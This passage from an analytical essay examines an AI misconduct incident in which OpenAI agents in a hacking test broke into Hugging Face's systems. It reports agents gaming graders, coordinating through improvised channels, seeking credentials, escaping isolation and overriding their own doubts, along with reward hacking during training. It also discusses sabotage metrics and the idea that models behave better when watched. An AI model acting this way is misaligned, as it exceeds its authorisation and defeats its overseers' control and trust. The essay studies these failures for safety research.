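The measure can also class purposeful misconduct as incoherent, because it shows whether repeated runs agree, not whether the agent had a purpose in any one of them. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in a share *q* of runs, and count sabotage as 1 and good conduct as 0. The squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which add up to *q*. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total, or 1 − *q*. An agent that commits sabotage in 5 per cent of runs therefore scores 95 per cent, even if it plans each act for days.

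For the same reason, a finding that larger models have more consistent preferences would not contradict Hägele and colleagues. A model could always rank outcomes in the same order and still fail unpredictably on a long task because it lost track of what it was doing. To show a conflict, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same decisions and check whether the model's actions follow its stated ranking.

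### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

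The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its products. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

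Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

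OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in the grader. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the grader worked.

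The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Many agents wanted both, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

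Self-preservation seems to have had little influence. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or even end their runs, because the results might help the others. This is hard to reconcile with Soares's prediction that the incentive to survive will override trained restraint. However, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. The agents were apparently willing to pursue power over computer systems to get a better test score.

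The agents often knew they were exceeding their task. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried to.

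These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that they took a while to notice, and they did not have time to check carefully how it classified motives.

The incident also shows how measuring coherence across runs could miss coordinated misconduct. Hundreds of agents worked together for days toward a shared aim, but most of the agents that OpenAI started never used the message board, so the misconduct would probably look largely random on the measure that Hägele and colleagues used.

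### Failed restraint, learned habit or faulty isolation

The intrusion required new abilities. The agents found software vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers and divided complex work among themselves. But the models had already misbehaved during earlier training, so rising capability does not seem to have overcome a restraint that worked until then.

OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the incident and found that cheating had increased as the runs went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Models also increasingly probed the systems around them, particularly when expected tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded that too.

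OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this skill carried over to unofficial channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents had access to an earlier message board.

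A learned habit of gaming graders therefore explains the agents' conduct better than a sudden loss of restraint. The evidence does not show how much capability contributed, because the models became more capable during the same training that rewarded their cheating. Greater size was probably not the main cause, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. To separate the causes, developers would have to train two copies of a model to the same level of skill and remove the rewards for cheating from one copy's training.

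Faulty isolation explains how the misconduct reached another company, but not why the agents attempted it. With better isolation, the same agents would presumably have tried and failed. In early July, OpenAI had already taken a compromised internal service offline and blocked the weaknesses that agents had used, but this didn't stop agents from looking for other ways out. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

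The models still had some restraint, however. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises other systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The simpler test setup evidently did not bring out this restraint, which fits the other evidence that the effects of safety training depend on context.

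Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that misbehave might not be enough. If 5 per cent would otherwise misbehave, 1 in 2,000 still would, or about 10 agents out of 20,000. A single agent can pass what it discovers to all the others on a shared message board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

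### A sudden break or a series of repairs

Soares expects alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward. He points out that records for speed, altitude and cargo rose sharply once humans, a single species, began to build machines. If AI capabilities rise in the same way, a model's good behaviour before the leap will be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. If failures are gradual, weaker models will show them first, at low rates and in particular settings, and developers will have a chance to fix them.

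The intrusion into Hugging Face developed gradually. Agents posted the first known request on an improvised message board on 12 May. By 26 May they had gained unauthorised internet access, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began about two weeks later. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

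The agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning and seldom tried to hide it from people, but signs of trouble may not always be so easy to find. A model that concealed its misconduct could deteriorate for months and then appear to fail suddenly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and suggests it could be the last.

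To tell the two patterns apart, researchers could test each new model in the same set of situations where behaving well conflicts with its goal. The situations should differ in how much the model could gain and how likely it is to succeed. In the earlier inequality, each situation has its own threshold for *p*. If failures are gradual, models should first fail where the incentive to misbehave is strongest, and the failure rate should rise steadily from one model to the next. A fix that works in one model should also mostly work in its successor.

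In a sudden break, one model would behave well in nearly every situation, and the next would deceive its operators, resist shutdown and exceed its authority, even in situations where earlier repairs had worked. A patchwork of learned heuristics alone does not predict this. Something would have to undermine all the heuristics at once, such as a goal that they all obstruct, or a new principle that the model uses to reinterpret its values.

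A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so researchers would also have to compare test results with records of how models behave in ordinary work. If misconduct is much more common in ordinary work than in tests, good test results give little assurance that the next model will be safe.
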